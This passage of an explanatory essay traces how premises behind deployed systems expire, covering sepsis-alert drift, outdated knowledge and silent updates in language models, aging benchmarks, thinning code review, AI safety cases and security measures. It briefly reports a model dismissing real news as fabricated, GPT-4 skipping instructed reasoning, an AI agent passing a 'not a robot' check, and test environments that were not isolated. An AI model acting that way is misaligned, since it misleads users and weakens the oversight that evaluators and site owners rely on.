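*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a letter to a medical journal, attributes the problem at Michigan to a change in the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. Covid also causes fever, so fever became weaker evidence of sepsis. If this is right, P(Y | X) had changed and many of the extra alerts were wrong.

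Wong and colleagues are more cautious, although one of them, Karandeep Singh of Michigan, also signed the letter. They point out that hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. In that case P(X) had changed, and the alerts might have been as accurate as before.

The cancellations cannot explain everything. Even if none of the patients who stayed away would have set off an alert, the same 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would be 14%, not 21%. The hospitals must also have had more patients who set off alerts. Some were probably very ill and needed attention, while others may just have had a fever from Covid. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so we cannot tell from their figures how many patients were in each group.

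The model may also have been weak from the start. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports an independent validation in which the model detected only 33% of sepsis cases and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Nurses who already ignored most alerts would have had little patience for more of them.

A simple monitor could have caught the change. The share of patients with alerts had stayed at 9% or 10% for eight weeks before the first Covid case. It rose to 11% after one week, 15% after two and 21% after three. A limit of 12% would have raised an alarm about a week before Michigan paused the model. The hospital would still have had to check whether the alerts were correct, and even correct ones might not have been useful. As Wong and colleagues note, many hospitals designed their response to sepsis alerts for bacterial infections, and Covid is caused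 by a virus.

### What teams monitor in practice

The best recent evidence on practice comes from a review of publications and a set of group interviews. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, including many web pages of companies that sell monitoring tools. Changes in inputs and in predictions were among the properties these sources monitored most often. Only two sources monitored concept drift, but this overstates the gap, because teams that compare predictions with outcomes will notice the effects of concept drift, and the review counts that separately as predictive performance. However, such comparisons need correct answers, and 15 sources reported that these were late or missing.

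The review found little evidence that monitoring tools work. Of the 78 sources that presented a tool or method, 45 offered no formal evaluation and 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions. Only nine evaluated it in live use. Almost all the unevaluated claims came from outside the academic literature. A bank that buys a drift detector therefore can't rely on published results and should test it on its own records, for example by replaying a past change and counting how many days the detector takes to flag it.

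*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven discussions with 37 practitioners at six organisations, mostly banks and online retailers. Teams in six of the seven discussions tracked the model's predictions as a general sign of trouble. In six discussions, the most common cause of failure was a fault in the data, such as an empty field or a table that had stopped updating. One team discovered after a few months that a filter had been discarding a quarter of its data.

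Measuring outcomes was harder. Two teams recorded a small share of the model's predictions without acting on them, so that they could compare those predictions with what happened. Others said that regulations or the risk of losses ruled this out. Several teams relied on colleagues in other departments to tell them when a result looked wrong, much as Michigan relied on its nurses.

These accounts come from people willing to discuss their monitoring, and Leest and colleagues did not check them against dashboards or incident records. But if data faults are the most common failure, monitoring inputs is more useful than the example of the thieves suggests, because an empty field is easy to see there.

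### Whether drift alarms are worth having

Many practitioners complain that most drift alarms are harmless. In the group discussions, one said of the measurements that "they naturally go up or down", and two teams reported that extensive monitoring produced many false positives. Nobody in either study measured what share of alarms is harmless, but arithmetic suggests it can be very high. If the bank's 200 daily tests raise 730 false alarms a year and also detect ten harmful changes, only about one alarm in 74 matters. Staff who investigate dozens of harmless alarms will eventually stop reading the alarms.

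Defenders of monitoring reply that alarms need context. In their earlier review, Leest and colleagues give the example of an online shop with a model that predicts which customers will leave. An alarm goes off because younger users are visiting fewer pages. If a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers has temporarily changed the mix of visitors, the shop can wait. If a competitor's sale has drawn the younger users away, the model needs retraining. If somebody has changed the format of the data, engineers have to repair it. The statistics look the same in all three cases, but the shop could quickly tell them apart by checking its marketing calendar and error logs.

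Context can also reveal a change that no test of the inputs would identify as harmful. The letter on dataset shift mentions troponin, a protein that doctors measure when they suspect a heart attack. When a hospital adopts a more sensitive test, a detectable level no longer means what it used to. Someone who knows about the new test can warn those responsible for the model before it makes a wrong prediction.

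A second signal can provide context with less effort. One team in the discussions treated a change as important only if several signals moved together, such as the number of empty fields and the distribution of predictions. Suppose the bank tests each of its 200 inputs and the model's referral rate daily at the 1% level, and investigates only when the referral rate and at least one input raise an alarm on the same day. If the false alarms are independent, the number of days with something to investigate falls from about 316 a year to three. In practice it would be somewhat higher, because the referral rate depends on the inputs. The bank will also miss any change in thieves' habits that leaves the referral rate unchanged, even if an input test detects it.

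The critics are right that an alarm about one input is a poor reason to interrupt anyone, let alone to retrain a model. The bank should reserve urgent alarms for the referral rate, precision and early complaints, which are closer to the harm it wants to prevent, and for fields that go blank, since this is rarely harmless. Results from the other input tests can go into a log that analysts consult when an urgent alarm goes off.

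The reply about context is also right, but it depends on somebody having recorded the context. Teams in the group discussions had no systematic record of outside events and had to ask business analysts what had happened. A premise register helps because it names an owner for each premise. If a supermarket promotion suddenly doubles grocery payments, the analysts can call the card product manager, who probably knew about the promotion weeks before any test detected the change.

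## Premises about language models and AI agents that expire

The bank trained its fraud model itself, so it knows which data the model learned from and when the model last changed. A language model is trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Most organisations rent language models from the companies that make them, and the bank would know much less about a rented model. Suppose it builds a customer assistant on one. The bank's software sends each question to the provider through an API, the interface that lets one program use another, and passes the answer back. The bank's programmers also use AI agents to write code. Both uses rely on premises that can fail within months, even if the bank changes nothing.

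### What the model learned is still true

A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, its training cut-off, and keeps giving answers from that text after they have gone out of date. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes these stale answers from invented ones. When asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small and old model, named Tuchel, a former coach of the club. A stale answer is harder to catch than an invented one because anyone who checks it may find old web pages that confirm it.

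A provider's published cut-off date is a poor guide to how recent a model's knowledge is. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) tested models on facts from successive quarters and found that the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, ten quarters before its published cut-off of December 2023. The models' own reports are not much more reliable. Llama still reported knowledge of facts for seven quarters after its accuracy had collapsed, while GPT-5 answered 76% of the questions correctly but reported knowledge of only 38% of the facts. A model may not even have a single cut-off date. *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports that several models have more than one partial cut-off, possibly from different stages of training.

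A model can also give the old answer despite having learned about the change. In 2025 Vietnam reorganised its local government and merged many administrative units into others. *ViAdminShift* (2026) asked 16 models about the absorbed units without mentioning a date, and 12 of them gave only the old answer at least 89% of the time. For most models that had learned about the reform, a test would have detected that knowledge only if its questions mentioned the reform. One possible reason for the old answers is that far more text exists about the old units than about the new ones.

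Many models also get today's date wrong. Storyboard18 reports that in November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy could not convince Google's Gemini 3 that it was no longer 2024. When he showed it news articles, the model called them fabrications. He had forgotten to turn on its search tool, and the model accepted the date once he turned it on.

The usual remedy is to put the date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator sends with every request. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) found that this only partly works. The study measured the year a model states when asked and the year its grammar implies, which is the first year after which it is more likely to continue an opening such as "In 1990 there" with "is" or "will" than with "was". A system prompt with a different year changed the stated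 year in 94.6% of cases but the implied year in only 1.7%. The models were small, and choosing verb tenses is very different from answering customers' questions, so we can't conclude that the bank's assistant would often be wrong. But if the assistant gives the right date when asked, that is weak evidence that it takes the date into account elsewhere.

Outdated knowledge can do more damage in code, because programs rely on libraries of ready-made functions that change from version to version. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 29 versions of three widely used Python libraries. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were five to ten percentage points less accurate on functions that had changed between versions than on unchanged ones. Telling a model which version the project used made no measurable difference. In many of the errors, the model chose the wrong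 function but one that exists in the same library, so the code may run and pass automatic checks.

Cipollone and colleagues also report that documentation raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Part of this gain probably has nothing to do with outdated knowledge, because the documentation described what the missing function should do. Without it, the model saw only unfinished code and had to guess. The models also had no tools and no time to reason. An agent that can look things up might do better, but only if it recognises that its knowledge may be out of date.

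To check the assistant, the bank could collect 50 questions whose answers changed on known dates and ask each one alone, then with today's date, and then with a mention of the change. If the model is wrong every time, it lacks the knowledge, and the bank has to supply the current documents with each request. If it is right only when the question mentions the change, it has the knowledge but defaults to the old answer, so asking the questions alone after the next update could mislead the bank again. The bank can also run an agent's code against the exact library versions it uses and treat every warning about an outdated function as an error. This won't catch a function that still works but is the wrong one, so the bank also needs tests of what the code does.

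### The model behind the service is unchanged

A provider can change a model without changing its name or the API. Concern about this became widespread in 2023, when *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. When asked whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, the March version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%. The prompt told the model to think step by step, but the June version skipped the reasoning and simply answered, so its average response was four characters long, compared with 638 in March.

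Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a model's behaviour can change without a loss of ability. Providers seldom repeat the expensive training that gives a model its abilities, but they regularly adjust how it responds. The first version of the study had tested only prime numbers, so Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers. They found that the March version of GPT-4 called nearly every number prime and the June version called nearly every number composite. Neither version was really testing for divisors, so both were about equally bad at identifying primes.

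The figures of 84% and 51% come from a later version of the study, in which half the numbers were composite. This does not fully answer the criticism, because most of those composites were easy to identify. Chen and colleagues drew them at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about 95% of composites have a factor below 30. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded these numbers to rule out shortcuts like looking at the last digit. A model that identified easy composites and called everything else prime would do well on Chen and colleagues' test and badly on Narayanan and Kapoor's. The later results also support the claim about behaviour. Without the instruction to think step by step, the March version scored only 60%, against 51% for June, so most of the difference came from whether the model followed the instruction.

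Narayanan and Kapoor seem to be right about the model's ability, but this is little help to an operator. They also say that a product built on the old behaviour can break even though the model could still do the job with a different prompt.

Newer measurements suggest that unannounced changes are fairly common at some providers. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints (addresses where a provider offers a particular model). Each time, they requested one token (a word or part of a word) and the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly, but a lasting shift in their averages means something has changed. Over more than four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models whose weights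 (the values set in training) are public, and none were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

Nobody has confirmed these changes. Two providers did not reply to Chauvin and colleagues, and two others declined to give details. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, or show whether the answers got worse. But it costs only about 14 cents a year per endpoint, so it makes a good first alarm for endpoints that return the probabilities. Only 23% of those that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, which gives access to many providers, did so. For other models, the bank could send a fixed set of questions every day and compare the answers, although this is less sensitive and costs more.

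Providers announce model retirements in advance, but operators often act late. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for changes that moved an application off a retired OpenAI, Anthropic or Google model. He estimates that 82% of these changes came after the provider had shut the model off. Only 27% of the late changes came within a month of the shutdown.

Kim describes these applications as having already started to fail, which is more than his data show. Two people read a sample of the late changes and classified 40% as repairs to a working product. Another 45% looked like planned changes with no mention of a fault, and most of the rest were tidying up. Clear repairs therefore make up about a third of all the migrations. However, the search could not find projects that broke and were never fixed.

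Longer notice seems to help developers migrate on time. After Anthropic's notices of 60 to 114 days, 89% of migrations were late, compared with 13% for an OpenAI service that had a year's notice. But migrating from that service required developers to rewrite their code, which may have made them plan ahead. And 97% of migrations from one OpenAI model were late despite six months' notice.

In about 8% of the migrations in the sample, the application caught the error and hid it by returning an apology, an empty result or a made-up answer. One app that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" for every photo. Its programmers presumably added this default so that users would never see an error message.

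Operators have to move to a replacement model in time, and the replacement has to work. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably worse if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score rose on all three sets of questions, but between 5% and 8.3% of the questions in each set became reliably worse. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points under strict marking but by only 0.04 points when the marking ignored superficial differences in format. An operator whose software reads the model's output would notice that drop, but a person reading the same output might not.

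Repeating each question helps separate real declines from chance. Suppose the bank has 200 test questions, the old model answers each correctly 90% of the time, and the new model's success rate drops to 60% on 20 of them. If each question is asked once per model, a question that became worse has a 36% chance of going from right to wrong (0.9 × 0.4), and an unchanged question has a 9% chance (0.9 × 0.1). The test would therefore flag about seven questions that became worse and 16 that did not. With 50 repetitions, a question that became worse would typically go from 45 correct answers to 30, which is hard to mistake for chance.

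The bank can therefore prepare for a model's retirement in two ways. Kim suggests an automatic check that compares the model names in the code with the providers' published retirement dates and blocks new releases as a date approaches. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes "compatibility gates", which stop an organisation from adopting an updated model until it has passed the organisation's own tests. A gate works only if the old model is still available while the tests run, so the bank has to start testing well before the shutdown date.

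### The test still measures the system

The bank's tests have the same problem as its models. A test is informative only while some systems pass it and others fail, and its answers are still right. AI has improved so quickly that many tests no longer meet the first condition.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. Only five of its 228 tasks take a person at least 16 hours. A model that completes half of all such tasks has about a 19% chance of completing at least four of a random five, and four is the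 number expected from a model that completes 80% of them. METR's estimates also draw on the shorter tasks, but when a model completes nearly all of those, the results provide little information about its limit.

A benchmark can also have flaws that nobody notices until systems become good enough to expose them. SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix real bugs in open-source software, then runs tests on the fix. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, all of which models often failed. Of those 138, at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and in February 2026 it said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

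These two faults shift the score in opposite directions, so the result can look plausible even when both are present. The 59.4% is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a model could score above 84% only by luck or by reproducing solutions it had seen. In practice, faulty tests reject only some correct solutions, so 84% isn't an exact ceiling. But when the best models score close to it, a two-point difference between them could easily come from the tests or from what the models have memorised.

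The reference answers in tests of factual knowledge go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) examined five widely used tests and found that a considerable share of their reference answers were no longer true. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 answers in a test have changed. A model that knows all the current facts would score 90%, while one that knows only the old answers would score 100%. An operator who chose by score would pick the model with outdated knowledge.

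Before their main experiment, Xu and Wu ran a check that any operator could copy. They took 30 questions from each of 11 public tests and put each question to three models ten times. They counted the questions that at least one model answered correctly between 10% and 90% of the time, because a question that every model always gets right or always gets wrong can't reveal a difference. They required at least 35% of a test's questions to qualify. In three of the best-known tests, GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and IFEval, only 7% to 27% did.

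The bank could repeat this every six months with its own questions, replace those that have become too easy, and check the reference answers against current documents. It should also keep some questions private so they can't end up in a provider's training data. If it replaces many questions at once, it also needs to run the old model on the new set, or it won't know whether a change in the score comes from the model or the questions.

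### People can check the output

Many organisations rely on people to catch AI's mistakes. This assumes that those people have enough time, which becomes less likely as AI produces more.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company whose technical chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's output with AI. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before the company merges it into its product. By April 2026, the average active developer produced 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The company's total had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

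Human reviewers did not keep up with the growth in pull requests. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. If the 89% also applied in early 2025, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, because the total also grew greatly.

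Yet He and colleagues report that the share of pull requests the company merged stayed "essentially flat", and the share that undid earlier changes (reverts) fell slightly. Perhaps the automated reviewers catch most of what people used to catch, or many of the human reviews were never necessary. As some further support for this, they found that in the two weeks after the company merged an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

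These measures may also have stopped detecting bad code. A steady merge rate means little if the company has become less strict about what it merges. Somebody has to notice a fault before anyone can undo the change that caused it, and people notice fewer faults in code they haven't read. Some faults also take longer than two weeks to appear, and neither measure covers outages or code that is becoming harder to maintain. He and colleagues raise several of these points and say they cannot rule out a loss of quality.

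Two other figures in the study make the second reading more plausible. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, according to a footnote that gives no reason for the drop, so the share the company did not merge rose by two-thirds. Bug fixes per developer also grew faster than pull requests in general, by 2.6 times compared with 1.8. These may be fixes for old faults that developers finally had time to deal with or for new faults in AI-written code, and the data don't show which.

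The flat rates are fairly good evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse, but not that people can check AI output, because people at this company checked less and less of it. The company now relies instead on the premise that automated reviewers catch what people would have caught, which neither rate measures directly.

It is hard to say how typical this company is, because it paid for unlimited use of AI tools and had many new projects, where AI helps most. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at the projects of 224 organisations that develop AI and found that people reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysts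 weighted the results by contributor. This suggests a few very productive people account for most of the gap, and that an average over a whole organisation may hide where review has stopped.

The bank could check the premise directly by adding 50 realistic faults each quarter to changes awaiting review, recording how many the reviewers find, and removing the rest before release. If reviewers found 45 a year ago and find 30 now, the premise is failing even if the merge and revert rates haven't changed. The bank could also plant the same faults for its automated reviewers and compare which ones each group misses. Reviewers will object if they learn about this afterwards, so the bank should tell them beforehand that some faults are deliberate, but not which ones.

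The bank should also have someone thoroughly re-examine a random sample of the changes that reviewers approved without comment. Planted faults test reviewers only on the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant, and this sample may reveal others.

### The safety argument still applies

Developers of advanced AI have begun to write safety cases like those for automated vehicles. A developer might argue, for example, that a model is safe to release because it cannot carry out a serious cyberattack, and cite its poor results on a set of hacking tasks as evidence. This argument holds only if the tasks are still hard enough to matter and the developer releases the same model it tested.

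It also depends on the testers having elicited the model's best performance. The March version of GPT-4, for instance, did much better on prime numbers when prompted to think step by step. A claim that a model cannot do something can become false months after release if users find a better way to prompt it or connect it to better tools. In 2026, several developers also discovered that test environments they had believed to be isolated were not, which undermined any safety argument that relied on the isolation.

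*Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes a way to keep such arguments up to date. It uses software to link the safety performance indicators from UL 4600 to the claims in an AI safety case. When an indicator crosses its threshold, the software marks the linked claim and everything that depends on it for review. For the hacking argument, the threshold might be set on the share of difficult tasks that the model completes with the best tools available that month. The paper demonstrates the method on a template for a safety case about cyberattacks, which shows that engineers can build the links but not that the links would have caught a real failure.

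A safety argument can also rely on what a company has promised to do. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. A customer or regulator could reasonably have relied on that promise. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies instead on published plans for improving safety and on regular risk reports.

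Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. The original promise rested on the premise that a pause by one company would reduce the danger, and Anthropic had come to think this was false unless the others paused too. If so, rewriting the policy was what a company should do when it finds an obsolete premise.

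Critics thought the change removed the most important part of the policy. Transformer, a publication about AI, called its article *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). A promise to pause is most useful when pausing would mean losing ground to competitors, and the new condition releases the company in that situation. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in deciding that the old premise had failed. The article's title was too strong, since Anthropic reported that August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. But it chose to do so at the time, without having committed to it beforehand, so customers cannot count on it pausing again.

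Anthropic may well be right that pausing alone would achieve little. The critics are right that outsiders relied on a different premise, that Anthropic would stop at a certain point, and that this is no longer true, whatever the merits of the change. The bank can guard against relying on an outdated policy by recording every provider policy its safety argument uses, with the version, the date and the exact sentence it relies on. When a provider publishes a new version, someone at the bank should first check whether that sentence is still there. If it is gone, the bank needs other evidence for the claim it supported, or has to stop making the claim.

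## Security measures built on what attackers could not do

A security measure, such as a password check or an encrypted connection, rests on a premise about what attackers cannot do. Attackers are always looking for a way to make that premise false, whereas nobody was trying to make the horizontal bias overflow on Ariane 5. The premise fails when somebody works out how to do what the designers thought impossible, and that person has good reason to keep quiet. A thief might use the discovery only once, on one rich customer, and no statistical test on millions of payments would detect it.

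Error rates also mean less when someone is attacking the system. Suppose an identity check wrongly accepts one impostor in 1,000. A thief who can make 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and a thief who learns which attempts succeed can repeat them. An operator that waits for its own losses will therefore usually find out too late, so the best signpost for a security premise is the first credible demonstration, anywhere, that someone can do what was assumed to be impossible.

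### The early Internet's trusting users

The early Internet mainly connected researchers who had little reason to deceive each other. Its designers followed the "end to end arguments", which hold that the network should mostly just carry data and leave other functions to the computers at its ends. This works well when the people at both ends want the same thing. In *Rethinking the design of the Internet*, Blumenthal and Clark (2001) examined what happened to this design as the network became commercial and attracted ordinary consumers. They thought the loss of trust between users might be the most fundamental change to the Internet.

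E-mail shows why such a premise is hard to replace. Under the original protocol, the sending computer states who a message is from, and the receiving computer accepts it without checking. The owner of an e-mail domain can now publish a list of the computers that may send its mail, and can sign each message. But these measures work only if the sender adopts them and the receiver checks. If half of all senders and half of all receivers take part, independently of each other, only a quarter of messages are checked. A receiver who rejected everything else would lose a lot of genuine mail, so for years few receivers were strict. Google and Yahoo increased the pressure on senders in 2024, when they began to require authentication for bulk mail to their users.

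The replacement adds the premise that a message from an authenticated domain is honest, which is false if a thief registers a domain with a similar name. Users therefore also rely on their mail provider to filter messages. In *The end-to-end argument and application design*, Clark and Blumenthal point out that such servers don't seem like "ends", so the original division into a network and its ends no longer makes clear where a function belongs. Their later paper makes trust central to that decision.

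Routing, the process of finding a path for data between networks, has a similar history. Each network's operator announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, and the neighbours traditionally trusted the announcement and passed it on. In 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube within Pakistan by announcing a route to YouTube's addresses, but the announcement spread abroad and made YouTube unreachable in much of the world for about two hours. The holder of a block of addresses can now sign a statement saying which network may announce them. This helps only where other operators check the statement, and it doesn't verify the rest of the path. It also relies on the registries that certify who holds which addresses.

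No single organisation could abandon either protocol, because it would lose contact with everyone who still used it. The bank can change its own fraud model in a few weeks, but replacing a premise in a shared protocol takes decades, during which the old and new versions have to work together.

### Voices and puzzles

Some banks verify customers on the phone with software that compares their voice with an earlier recording. The premise is that nobody else can produce the customer's voice. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley published listening tests in 2025 in which people judged an AI copy of a voice to belong to the same person as the original about 80% of the time. In July of that year, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve conference that AI had defeated voice authentication, and said it terrified him that some financial institutions still accepted it.

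Neither is a measurement of a bank's system. The Berkeley tests used human listeners, and software may be better or worse at spotting a copy. Altman co-founded a company that offers another way to prove that someone is human, so he isn't neutral. But a bank would be unwise to wait for a better figure. Its supplier's error rate may come from tests with other people's voices, and could then be accurate for human impostors without covering machine-made copies.

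The usual replacement for voice identification is to have the customer approve the request in the bank's app on a registered phone. This adds the premise that only the customer controls the phone. It also makes the procedure for lost phones part of the security measure. If customers can register a new phone by calling the bank and being identified by voice, the bank still relies on their voices.

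Websites use puzzles, often called CAPTCHAs, to keep out automated visitors. Some ask visitors to read distorted letters or pick out the pictures that contain a bus. The premise is that people find these tasks easy and machines don't. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich reported that their program could solve all the image puzzles in a widely used Google version. In July 2025, a user posted screenshots of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent ticking a box to confirm that it was not a robot.

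Making CAPTCHA puzzles harder stops helping once machines are better at them than people. If 90% of people and 95% of machines pass, the puzzle rejects people at twice the rate it rejects machines. Many sites therefore rely more on how a visitor's browser behaves, or ask the device's maker to confirm that the device is genuine. These sites now assume that a person is operating the ordinary browser or genuine phone, and this too may become false as people let programs operate their devices.

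A site's owner should also ask what the puzzle was for. Whoever installed it assumed that automated visitors were unwelcome, but some of them are now AI agents shopping on behalf of genuine customers. A ticket seller that only wants to stop one buyer from taking all the seats could limit the number of tickets per payment card. That works for both people and programs, as long as one buyer can't easily obtain hundreds of cards.

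### Paying outsiders to report flaws

Many software projects pay outsiders who report security flaws, an arrangement called a bug bounty. Somebody has to check every report, so a bounty is workable only if few people submit reports without having found a flaw. This was a reasonable premise when a convincing report took hours to write, but AI can now write one in seconds.

curl, a program for transferring data, is a good example because its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has described each stage in public. The project has a very small core team, though AISLE (2026), a company that sells AI tools for finding flaws, puts the number of installations at 30 billion. During 2025 the team received more and more machine-written junk, and on 1 February 2026 it ended its bounty.

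According to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), junk reports had stopped being a problem by the time the project returned to the reporting site HackerOne in March. The team was confirming 15% to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. But reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, which was already more than twice that of earlier years, and almost all of them showed signs of AI. If the share of real flaws is about the same as in those earlier years, the team now has more than four times as many flaws to repair and reports to reject.

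The curl project ended the payments and changed its reporting site during the same months that AI tools improved, so we can't tell which of these did most to get rid of the junk. The volume of reports rose, so removing the money wasn't enough to protect the team's time.

The team has had to change its procedure twice since then. It accepted no vulnerability reports in July, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss*. In October, about ten new reports a day arrived over a weekend and the days after it. By the end of that week, the team had thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities to deal with, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. If ten reports a day take an hour each to check and 15% are real, the team spends eight and a half hours a day on invalid reports.

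Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) describes a policy under which people must report flaws of low or medium severity publicly from 26 October, while serious ones stay private. The team had quickly rated over 90% of recent submissions below "high", so the policy moves most of the work into the open, where anyone can help. The new premises are that minor flaws will do little harm between publication and repair, and that reporters can recognise a serious flaw before they publish it, though those in doubt can still report privately.

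Google, by contrast, stopped accepting reports of product flaws under its open-source bounty on 1 October because the vast majority of the automated ones were invalid, according to ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026). Payment may still attract invalid reports there, or curl's reporters may use better tools. According to Google's *Expanding Transparency*, its wider reward programme now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, at three times the average length.

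A project can also rely on reporters it already knows. AISLE says in its own press release that curl's team accepted 28 of the 29 findings it submitted in August. The release also quotes Stenberg praising AISLE's findings as accurate and crediting the skilled people who back them up. A project that gives known reporters priority assumes they will stay accurate, and it risks leaving a stranger's report of a serious flaw unread.

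### Ninety days to repair a flaw

Someone who finds a flaw in another organisation's software usually reports it privately and waits before publishing the details. The customary wait is 90 days, a deadline popularised by Project Zero, a Google team that searches for flaws in widely used software. The deadline gives the vendor time to fix the flaw and a reason not to delay.

In The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security analyst Himanshu Anand identifies four premises behind this custom: the finder is probably the only person who knows about the flaw, any others who find it will take their time, the vendor has a comfortable head start, and attackers need days or weeks to exploit a flaw after seeing the patch. Anand thinks all four are now false. When he reported a flaw in an online shop, he learned that ten other people had reported it in the previous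 six weeks.

ZDNet's *Google Project Zero shifts to full 90-day disclosures to improve patch uptake* reported that vendors had fixed 97.7% of Project Zero's findings before the deadline. This fix rate, the old measure of success, is good evidence that vendors could work within 90 days, but it would have been the same if attackers had found half of the flaws in the meantime.

Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains why Project Zero has changed its disclosure policy. The team now finds several flaws a week in software where it once found a few a year, and attackers can do the same. Since 2021 it had given vendors up to 90 days to repair a flaw and users another 30 to install the repair. It dropped the 30 days in November 2026 because attackers can now work out a flaw from its repair almost at once. It plans to cut the 90 days to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January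 2028.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) identifies two premises that no longer hold: that people repair flaws at human speed, and that others are unlikely to find the same flaw independently. For reports from 1 January 2027 onward, Anthropic will shorten its 90-day disclosure timeline to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others.

A simple model shows when a shorter deadline helps. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody else finds a flaw within 90 days, and that the chance is the same each day. The chance within 30 days is then 1 − 0.9^(1/3), or about 3.5%. If AI makes rediscovery ten times as fast, the figures become 65% and 30%. Assume that vendors always finish by day 90, but that with a 30-day deadline a share f of them finish late, so that everyone learns of the flaw before the repair is ready. The shorter deadline exposes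 fewer flaws if

0.30 + 0.70f < 0.65,

which means that f has to be below about one-half. At the old rate of rediscovery, f would have had to be below about 7%. So 90 days may well have been right at first, and 30 days could be better now even if many vendors miss the deadline. The model is generous to the short deadline, though, because it treats one extra person knowing about a flaw as being just as bad as everyone knowing.

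The new policies thus rely on the premise that most vendors can repair a flaw in 30 days. Vendors told Project Zero that an aggressive deadline might make them repair the flaws it reports before more serious ones reported by others, or give up on the deadline. Silvanovich cites these concerns as reasons to shorten the deadline gradually. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the researcher Marcus Hutchins predicts that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up". ITPro also reports that the company VulnCheck has counted 100,000 vulnerabilities so far in 2026, more than double the total for all of 2025.

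curl shows how serious this objection is. If somebody had found a flaw on 1 July 2026 and started a 30-day clock that day, the details would have become public before curl reopened for reports on 3 August. Anthropic tries to reduce the burden by sending a repair with its report where possible, and it agrees a pace with maintainers before it sends many findings to one project. Both organisations also allow some exceptions, but they are rare at Project Zero, which has granted five in 12 years according to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

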